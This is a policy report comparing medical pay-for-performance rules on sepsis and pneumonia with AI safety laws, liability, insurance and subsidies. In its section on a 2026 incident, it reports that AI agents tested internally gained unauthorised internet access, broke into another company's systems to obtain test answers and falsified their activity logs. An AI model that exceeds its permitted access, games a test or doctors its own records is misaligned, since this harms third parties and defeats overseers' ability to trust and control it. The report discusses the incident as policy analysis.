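In *New Recommendations to Improve Sepsis Outcomes* (2023), the Infectious Diseases Society of America and other medical societies recommended retiring SEP-1 instead of paying for it. They and other critics worry that it leads doctors to give broad-spectrum antibiotics to patients who don't need them, and doubt that it saves lives.

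The evidence mostly supports the doubts about whether SEP-1 improves survival. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, followed 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 US hospitals from 2013 to 2017. Lactate testing rose as soon as SEP-1 began. The use of broad-spectrum antibiotics was already rising and did not start rising faster, which is some evidence against the critics' fear of overuse. The share of patients who died or went to a hospice did not change.

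In 2025, James Ford and colleagues reviewed 17 observational studies and found no strong evidence that SEP-1 reduces deaths (Abene 2025, *Reevaluating SEP-1*). Five studies found a significant benefit and seven did not, according to Marschner's summary. The evidence of a benefit was better for some groups, including patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis (Becker's Hospital Review, *SEP-1 does not affect mortality, study suggests*). Ford and colleagues want CMS to reconsider linking SEP-1 to payment.

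It is unclear why similar steps reduced deaths in New York but not nationally. New York had more room to improve, and its hospitals had to write their own protocols and train staff, whereas SEP-1 only scored hospitals on the care they gave. The two studies also used different methods, and Rhee and colleagues had no comparison group because SEP-1 began everywhere at once.

CMS has kept the SEP-1 measure, which HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) lists in the bonus scheme for every year through fiscal 2032. CMS is also adding sepsis to the readmission penalties from fiscal 2030, despite complaints that hospitals define sepsis differently. It estimates that the change will cost the average penalised hospital about $63,500 more.

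### When the evidence moves

Premature standardisation means fixing a practice in rules before the evidence for it has settled. Early goal-directed therapy for sepsis is a good example. Doctors monitor the patient through a central venous catheter, a tube in a large vein, and give fluids, drugs and blood to reach set targets within hours. An early trial found that this intensive treatment greatly reduced deaths, and it became part of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international set of guidelines (The Bottom Line's *Time to treatment and Mortality During Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*).

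Three later and larger trials, ProCESS, ARISE and ProMISe, found no benefit over usual care. They did not test whether early antibiotics work because, as Seymour and colleagues point out, more than three quarters of the patients had already received some of the basic steps before they were assigned to a treatment. The original package probably worked because of its simpler parts, such as recognising sepsis early and giving antibiotics and fluids promptly.

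The ProCESS trial was published in 2014, a year after New York required hospitals to set criteria for an invasive protocol. The use of central venous catheters then fell by 4.8 percentage points in the comparison states but by only 1.7 in New York. After adjustment, catheter use in New York by late 2015 was 4.8 points higher than expected. Kahn and colleagues suggest that doctors elsewhere stopped using the catheters because of the trial, while the rules encouraged New York's doctors to continue. They did not test this directly, and New York's hospitals used fewer catheters to begin with, so they had less room to reduce their use.

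New York had taken some precautions. It required criteria for invasive treatment only "where appropriate", told hospitals to update their protocols as evidence changed, and put time limits in guidance, which is easier to revise than a regulation. By June 2019, the rules no longer mentioned an invasive protocol (New York State Department of Health, *10 NYCRR § 405.4*, 2023).

SEP-1 may be harder to keep up to date because it specifies the treatment. The 2026 edition of the Surviving Sepsis guidelines updates or replaces many recommendations from 2021, according to Guideline Central's *SCCM/ESICM Sepsis Guideline Spotlight* (2026). Hallie Prescott, one of the guidelines' lead authors, said in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* that doctors should match antibiotics to the likely infection, because unnecessarily broad drugs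 harm useful gut bacteria. SEP-1 still rewards broad-spectrum treatment, and results from 2030 will affect payments in fiscal 2032 unless CMS changes the measure first.

The same guidelines still strongly recommend that hospitals run a sepsis programme with screening, standard procedures and regular improvement efforts. Such requirements may stay useful longer than a list of treatments, because hospitals can change the treatments without the rule having to change. *CDC's Hospital Sepsis Program Core Elements are associated with improved management* (Prescott, Heath and colleagues, 2026) links one such programme to better care and outcomes. In August 2026, eight medical societies also called for approaches broader than SEP-1 (Rhee, 2026, *Hospital Strategies to Improve Sepsis Outcomes*). They recommend immediate antibiotics for septic shock, and monitoring for both undertreatment and unnecessary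 broad-spectrum treatment, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *IDSA-Led Position Paper Calls for New Guidelines for Improving Sepsis Outcomes*.

### The four-hour rule for pneumonia

An older antibiotic target shows how a reasonable standard can harm patients it was not meant to cover. Several studies had found that older patients with pneumonia did better if they received antibiotics sooner. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, adopted a standard of giving antibiotics within four hours of arrival, and payers tied payments to it. In an editor's note published with Kahn and colleagues' study, Demetrios Kyriacou recalls that later research found doctors were wrongly diagnosing pneumonia in more patients and giving them antibiotics they did not need. The Joint Commission then revised the rule.

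An invented example shows why the target encouraged this. Suppose 100 patients arrive with a cough and fever, and 40 of them have pneumonia. If doctors wait for X-rays and tests, they treat 30 of the 40 in time and score 75%. If they give everyone antibiotics on arrival, they score 100%, but 60 patients get drugs they do not need. The score counts only patients with pneumonia, so treating the other 60 does not affect it.

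Studies of sepsis rules can have the same limitation. Kahn and colleagues found that infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use, fell by 1.8 points in New York relative to the other states. They had expected the rules to increase these infections. But the study included only patients with sepsis, so it would have missed infections among people doctors mistakenly treated for sepsis.

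### What a mandate needs and what it adds

A payer can offer a bonus under a contract, but a regulator needs a law that lets it give orders. New York already had a law that made its health department responsible for hospital quality and let the state set minimum standards for hospitals. The department did not need the hospitals' consent, although it reports that hospital associations supported the rules.

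A mandate also has to define what people must do and to whom. This is difficult for sepsis because doctors shown similar cases often disagree about which patients have it. New York let hospitals choose their own screening methods, which made the rules easier to adopt but the results harder to compare.

The regulator must then check that hospitals comply. New York reviewed each protocol and audited records at a random 10% of hospitals. More than 98% of reported cases were genuine severe sepsis or septic shock, which is good evidence that hospitals weren't padding their figures with healthier patients. The audit is less useful for finding patients like Rory Staunton, whose sepsis goes unrecognised.

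A mandate reaches hospitals that would never volunteer. About 250 hospitals nationwide volunteered for Premier's bonus scheme, while New York's rules covered every general hospital in the state, including 47 in rural areas. Care still varied among the hospitals that Seymour and colleagues studied, where the adjusted share of patients who received the three steps on time ranged from 53% to 97%. A mandate also does not supply the staff to carry it out. Kyriacou warns that hospitals without extra resources may divert existing ones from other critical care.

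## Frontier AI safety laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's sepsis rules required every hospital to write a protocol and follow it. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois similarly require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but each developer decides most of what goes into its framework. The EU also requires developers to test their models and reduce the risks they find.

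### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to "large" developers of these models, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

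The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

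A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, how it responds, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also explain how the developer protects model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

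The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. Developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for these risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

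The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut this maximum from $10 million while the bill was in progress, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but these fines apply only to large developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Lawmakers have since cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, adopted California's revenue threshold and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

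The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of SB 53's definitions word for word, but some of its duties are stricter. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and report incidents within 72 hours. They must also file an ownership statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services and, unlike under SB 53, pay a share of the law's administrative costs.

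Illinois followed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Advocates had also wanted audits in the two earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Researchers at the GW Regulatory Studies Center expect many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so the Illinois audits could affect how they behave in other states.

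### The EU

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

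A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Act also binds developers who don't sign. Alan Chan's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, notes that signatories commit to describing how they intend their models to behave.

| | Main duties apply to | Yearly outside audit | Maximum fine | Enforcer | Enforcement from |
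|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers with revenue over $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations | No | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | January 2026 |
| New York | The same | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Attorney General | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Nearly the same | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Attorney General | January 2027 |
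| EU | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2026 |

### Paying for reports and requiring them

Of the four, only the EU requires an alignment method by name, adversarial testing. The state laws mainly require documents. A regulator can easily check whether a developer published its framework and filed its reports on time. With more effort, it can check whether the developer did what it promised. But a developer that never promised to monitor its models' reasoning, for example, breaks none of these state laws by not monitoring it.

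Medicare's SEP-1 measure also began by rewarding hospitals just for reporting, but every hospital reported the same steps, so anyone could compare hospitals. AI developers choose their own danger thresholds and tests, which makes it hard to tell whether one framework is stricter than another. MIPS is a closer parallel, since clinicians pick their own measures, but AI developers have even more freedom because they write theirs.

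Unlike New York's sepsis rules, SB 53 does not require a regulator to approve what each developer writes. But this avoids requiring an alignment method by law before anyone knows whether it works, which New York may have done with an invasive sepsis treatment.

The California legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The duty to publish probably changes little for them, much like a bonus for doctors who are already near the maximum score. More importantly, a developer now breaks the law if it violates its own framework or quietly weakens it. The law also covers developers that had published little.

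### The 2026 incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to the internet and then to the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed cases in which their AI systems had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

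At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
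- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. That category excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". An independent review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking skill, not of deception. OpenAI therefore arguably should have reported the incident, if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, but the state's officials evidently disagreed.

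The gap was partly deliberate. The Assembly's analysis lists a change to the bill that narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. The San Francisco Public Press summed up the result for hacking as "no harm, no need to report". New York uses the same four definitions, so its 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied either.

Because OpenAI had no duty to report, it controlled much of what outsiders could learn. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated with its permission. Their access covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

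### The response in California

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company had opposed the law and was the first major developer to request changes to it. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Model conduct that could defeat another company's security and expose its confidential information would count as an incident, even if no one was injured. The change would also require OpenAI's competitors to monitor for the kind of incident that OpenAI had just disclosed voluntarily.

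In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revives parts of SB 1047, a bill he vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, believes it would have covered the OpenAI incident. He was running for Congress when he said so, and nobody can test the claim.

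The governor's order cannot change the definition of a reportable incident because the definition is in the statute, so lawmakers would have to amend SB 53 to widen it. Newsom's office points out that the law was designed to be updated, but the scheduled updates concern who it covers. By January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to do the same for incidents. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to achieve.

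Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the incident and could still seek a fine if OpenAI broke its own framework or made misleading statements about following it. In September, Mission Local reported no other enforcement step. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

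### How large are the fines?

SB 53's fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so one maximum fine is always less than 0.2% of that revenue. For a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, it is 0.01%, or about 53 minutes of revenue. The table compares this with the medical schemes.

| Scheme | Most money at stake |
|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation, revenue of $500 million | 0.2% of revenue |
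| SB 53, one violation, revenue of $10 billion | 0.01% of revenue |
| New York or Illinois, one repeat violation, revenue of $10 billion | 0.03% of revenue |
| EU AI Act, revenue of $10 billion | 3% of worldwide revenue |
| Medicare readmission penalties | 3% of Medicare's base payments |
| QOF at its height | 20 to 25% of practice income |

These percentages are not quite comparable. The readmission penalty applies only to a hospital's Medicare income, so it is a smaller share of the hospital's total revenue. The QOF paid practices every year, while a developer pays a fine only if someone discovers a breach and the state wins its case. If one breach in five leads to a fine, the expected fine for breaching SB 53 is at most $200,000 per breach.

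Fines could also add up. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a month of ignoring a framework could be one violation or many. The hypothetical developer would need to commit 300 violations, each fined at the maximum, to owe 3% of its revenue in fines.

A $1 million fine is probably enough to get a framework published, because writing one costs a large company little. It is much less likely to make a developer delay a release. If a new model earns the hypothetical developer $50 million a week, delaying its release by a week for more safety testing costs 50 times the maximum fine. Bad publicity from breaking the law may matter more than the fine, although publishing MIPS scores did not bring high-scoring doctors more referrals.

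Larger fines have drawbacks too. They might lead developers to put more effort into making their records look good, as some British practices seem to have done by excluding patients from their figures. Developers might also avoid the jurisdiction. GovAI researchers reported in June 2026 that companies have sometimes delayed releasing models in the EU and the UK, or not released them there at all. The AI Act cannot be the only reason, since it does not apply in the UK.

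### Disclosure as a first step

Supporters of these laws argue that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. If they act too early, they may lock in policies that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer, Bateman and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". SB 53 is meant to ease it by making developers, which have most of the expertise, disclose what they do and find. Officials can then check developers' claims and write better rules.

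Others with different politics reach a similar conclusion. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American and international approaches are converging on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state laws. According to MultiState, OpenAI also supports the state laws as the basis for a national standard.

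A developer can write a weak framework and comply with it, and the law may even encourage this. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every new model, while another promises outside testing "where appropriate". If each releases a model without outside testing, the first has broken its framework and may face a fine, but the second probably has not, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer promise.

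The laws partly address this problem. A developer must address all ten topics, and in New York it must do so in detail. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification, which journalists and rivals can criticise. Singer, Bateman and colleagues treat the amount of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make. But these measures, and any further detail California requires, depend on someone judging whether a framework is good, and SB 53 doesn't give any agency the job of rejecting a bad one.

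Verification is another weakness. ARI, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The first year supports this criticism, since the OpenAI incident became public through the company's voluntary disclosure. Yearly audits like those in Illinois should help, and Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. But an auditor who checks only compliance will pass a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework. Auditors also need better access than METR and Redwood had.

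The laws may also produce less evidence than their supporters hope. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must issue a yearly report, but only with anonymised totals. These could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which alignment methods prevent them.

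Better evidence does not always improve rules, either. CMS tied payment to SEP-1, its sepsis care measure, even though Rhee and colleagues had found no fall in deaths.

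## Liability and insurance for AI developers

People harmed by a company's product can sue the company for damages. The fines in the state AI safety laws are capped, but damages rise with the harm done. If a developer expected to pay for all the harm its models cause, it would have a reason to adopt any alignment method that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Developers may not expect to pay that much. The victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that AI agents make this harder to prove. If a user gives an agent a general task and the agent starts other agents that break the law, the victim may struggle to show that any person caused the harm or could have foreseen it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that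 courts also tend to judge care by the industry's usual practice. A developer that skips an alignment method is therefore unlikely to lose a case over it if its rivals skip it too. Under strict liability, usual practice doesn't matter because a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The victim must still prove that the company caused the harm.

### How a premium could reward a safety method

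A company that fears a large claim can pay a yearly premium to an insurer, which then pays claims up to a limit. Because the insurer now bears the loss, the company has less incentive to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it by inspecting their customers, making them pay the first part of any loss, and refusing claims from those who broke the policy's terms. They can also charge lower premiums to customers who use safety practices the insurer can check.

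The figures in this example are invented. A company that runs AI agents buys $50 million of liability cover, and for simplicity any claim would be for the full amount. The insurer's premium is its expected claims plus 40% for costs and profit. A monitoring system that costs $150,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of a claim from 1% to 0.6%.

| | No monitoring | Monitoring, insurer credits the full benefit | Monitoring, insurer credits half |
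|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim, as the insurer sees it | 1% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Expected claims | $500,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Premium | $700,000 | $420,000 | $560,000 |
| Discount | | $280,000 | $140,000 |

The system prevents $200,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. If the insurer credits the full benefit, the company gains $130,000 a year from using it. If the insurer can confirm only half the benefit, the company loses $10,000 and has no financial reason to use it. Like the health payers that preferred process indicators, an insurer will tend to favour what it can check easily. For example, it can more easily check that monitoring software is switched on than that staff act on its warnings.

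### When insurance has made an industry safer

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers responded to rising premiums by pooling confidential records of closed claims. They worked out what had gone wrong and recommended practices to prevent it, and doctors who adopted these paid 15 to 25% less in premiums. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. There is no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of this improvement came from the insurers' work.

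Other insurers have done little for safety. Trout cites research showing that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on how to avoid being sued. An insurer can reduce its payouts either by preventing harm or by helping its customers win in court. Clear, strict liability makes helping customers in court less useful, and Trout considers such liability one of the main conditions for insurance to improve safety.

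The effect of insurance also depends on the size of the risk. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has had little benefit or made pollution worse, while insurance against severe events such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced them. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million.

Specialist insurers tend to be better than general ones at preventing losses, and mutuals, which their customers own, do better still. Those customers benefit directly from preventing losses and can put pressure on careless members. Competition can discourage insurers from paying for prevention, because after one insurer has paid to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium.

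The American nuclear industry came to meet most of these conditions. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members. The insurer uses the inspections in setting premiums, and serious incidents have since fallen sharply. But the operators had liability insurance from a specialist insurer before the accident, and federal regulators could revoke a plant's licence. So the nuclear record is weak evidence that insurance would prevent a first catastrophe, or that it would work without a regulator.

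### Could developers pay for a catastrophe?

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay for the harm it causes. Such a company has less reason to be careful, because it can lose no more than it owns. Trout tested whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that private insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets and could easily pay. Many smaller developers probably could not. For OpenAI and Anthropic, their ability to pay depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. These judgements rest on the companies' finances in 2025, which were changing quickly.

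Trout concludes that developers do too little about catastrophic risks less because their assets are limited than because they are racing for market share, rivals can easily copy safety research, and founders are overconfident. Trout's earlier work argued that limited assets were the main reason. Developers also share a reputation, so each can rely on the others to protect it.

AI could do far more harm than the $20 billion that insurers can cover. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion for the United States alone, and note that many experts fear AI could help someone cause a pandemic. Suppose the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 and an alignment method would halve it. The method would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year. An uninsured developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so the method would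 reduce its expected loss by only $250 million a year. An insurer covering the first $20 billion would save $10 million. If the method cost $300 million a year, neither would have enough reason to pay for it.

Both arguments can be right, because liability could give the richest developers a strong incentive to prevent a $20 billion accident but a much weaker one to prevent the worst outcomes, such as losing control of a powerful model.

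Trout proposes requiring the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, and barring them from using their own insurance subsidiaries. Private insurers would probably refuse to sell policies much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers offer joint cover at a higher price if the developers did not. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

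Critics doubt that insurers could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Trout replies that even premiums based on crude facts, such as the scale of a company's operations, would make rapid expansion more expensive. Even if so, such premiums would not reward a developer for adopting an alignment method. Insurers have succeeded in pricing a new danger before. In the 1970s they put the chance of a serious nuclear incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which proved roughly right, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. But AI changes faster than reactors do, and the length of task that AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months.

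### Buried findings in cyber insurance

When a company with cyber insurance discovers a breach, it typically calls a hotline, and the insurer provides a lawyer who brings in technical investigators. Their findings could help other companies avoid the same attack, but could also help a victim prove that the company was negligent. Trout and colleagues report that some companies and insurers have therefore suppressed the findings, but do not estimate how often this happens.

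Cyber insurers were also slow to pool their data, and the largest formed a partnership to do so only in 2021. Trout and colleagues think that if insurers had agreed on minimum standards, they could have required basic protections such as two-factor authentication earlier. This might have reduced the ransomware attacks that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021.

The same could happen with AI. A developer that learns why its model deceived its operators has information that every other developer needs, and a strong legal reason to keep it private. Strict liability would weaken that reason, because evidence of carelessness would matter less, but a report could still help a victim prove what caused the harm. The anaesthetists avoided much of this problem by keeping individual claims confidential and publishing only the lessons. Trout and colleagues suggest a legal duty to report serious AI incidents,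 an anonymous database for other incidents, and a requirement by insurers for a technical report before they settle a major claim.

### The market in 2026

Most insurance for AI harm is unintended. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for covering it. Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, filed wording that has let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

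A few specialist insurers now sell policies for AI harms, such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright infringement. The largest cover up to $50 million. Three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, so one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. Insurers may therefore exclude large failures that begin with a model supplier. Existing policies almost always exclude nuclear harm, acts of war and critical infrastructure failure.

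Insurers can ask to see an audit before they sell a policy. Trout and colleagues compare four standards that an audit or a company's own review could follow:

| Standard | Certificate after an outside audit | Minimum test scores | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization | Yes | No | Probably every five years |
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US government | No | No | Every few years |
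| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | Yes | No | Not known |
| AIUC-1, from AIUC | Yes | Yes | Every three months |

AIUC-1 looks the most demanding, but three of the people who wrote the comparison work for AIUC, including the lead author. They acknowledge this and also list the standard's disadvantages, such as the burden on companies. They urge insurers to reward certification, which suggests that many do not yet.

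AIUC-1 covers companies that build or use agents and sets no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying models. The new policies may lead a bank to supervise its chatbot better, but they give a frontier developer little direct reason to change how it trains its models.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

Some proposals would give companies legal protection, called a safe harbour, if they meet a recognised standard. In one version, a certified company could use its certificate as a defence in court. In another, the government would license private organisations to test AI products, and courts would presume that the maker of a product that passed had taken proper care. The government could revoke a tester's licence.

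A safe harbour gives a developer a reason to adopt the required methods even if no insurer offers a discount, but it also reduces the incentive to do more than the standard requires. If lawmakers choose the standard too early, they may protect companies that follow outdated methods, as New York's sepsis rules may have done. Trout and colleagues oppose blanket immunity for certified companies. A presumption in the company's favour that a victim can overturn with evidence would preserve more of the incentive from liability than immunity would.

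*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a different kind of safe harbour, which would protect auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith. This protection would encourage people to look for problems without excusing developers who cause them.

### Who pays the certifier?

If developers choose and pay their own certifiers, a certifier that fails too many customers will lose business to a more lenient one. A safe harbour makes this worse by making the certificate more valuable to developers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, and want a waiting period for people who move between the two. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees American financial auditors,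 and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some contributors to their report work for organisations that assess AI systems. These organisations have an interest in the growth of auditing, though stricter independence rules would bind them too.

Having the insurer choose the auditor would help, because the insurer loses money if a bad product passes. But it would help only with losses that the insurer covers.

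Government payments can also discourage testing if they depend on catching unsafe companies. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator, which the government pays. In a hypothetical example, thorough testing costs the regulator 1 unit, and the government pays it 3 units only if it catches an unsafe company. Thorough testing may deter every company from behaving unsafely, in which case the regulator catches nobody and loses 1 unit. It would therefore do better not to test at all.

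Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. A thorough regulator then earns 3 − 1 = 2 units, while a careless one earns nothing if the government discovers what it missed. This requires the government to be able to find unsafe behaviour itself at least some of the time, which may be the hardest part.

### Methods without a record

Insurers have little reason to pay for research into alignment methods that nobody has tested. Trout expects a well-designed insurance requirement to help some research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and controlling agents that developers do not trust. A mutual insurer covering every leading developer would keep most of the benefit of that research among its members. But Trout does not expect insurers to fund entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing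 products.

The anaesthetists could learn from records of patients who had already been harmed. No such records exist for catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, and an insurer cannot wait for them. An insurer would offer a discount for a promising method only if it had evidence that the method worked and would otherwise have to pay for the harm the method prevented. A method that might stop developers from losing control of a much more capable model in five years would not reduce this year's claims.

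## Tax credits, prizes and purchasing for AI safety

Governments can pay for safety work that liability and insurance leave undone. Recent proposals would do this through tax credits, rewards, auctions and government contracts. Most start from the claim that developers spend less on safety than it is worth to everyone else.

### Why developers may underspend

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the developer's does not. Profits are then

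- for the developer, access fees minus the cost of running the model and its own spending on safety
- for each firm, sales minus production costs, the cost of safety failures, the access fee and its own spending on safety.

The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. A safer model saves the firms money, so they will pay more for it, but the developer receives only part of the saving.

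Suppose some extra training would cost the developer $10 million and save each of five firms $3.2 million, or $16 million in all. If the developer and each firm split that firm's saving equally, the developer recovers only $8 million, so it does not do the training. The firms would gain by paying for the training together, but each bargains alone. A 25% tax credit would cut the cost to $7.5 million, so the developer would do the training.

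In the model, fines for accidents raise total spending on safety, but they also reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise safety without reducing profits, but they cost public money and have to go to the right companies. When the firms do their own safety training, extra training by the developer mostly replaces it, so a modest subsidy to the developer saves the industry money without making the chatbots safer. A subsidy to the firms works better in that case. If the developer does so much training that the firms do none, the subsidy should go to the developer.

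Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, and the model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who buy nothing from the developer or the firms, so the developer could not recover the value of preventing it through higher fees. The shortfall is probably much larger for catastrophes, but we cannot estimate the difference from the model.

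### A tax credit for safety research

In March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticised SB 53, asked Congress for a 25% tax credit on research into AI security and responsible development. To qualify under its proposal, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish the findings and maintain a public safety framework. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would judge the claims, with advice from other agencies. The credit would expire after ten years.

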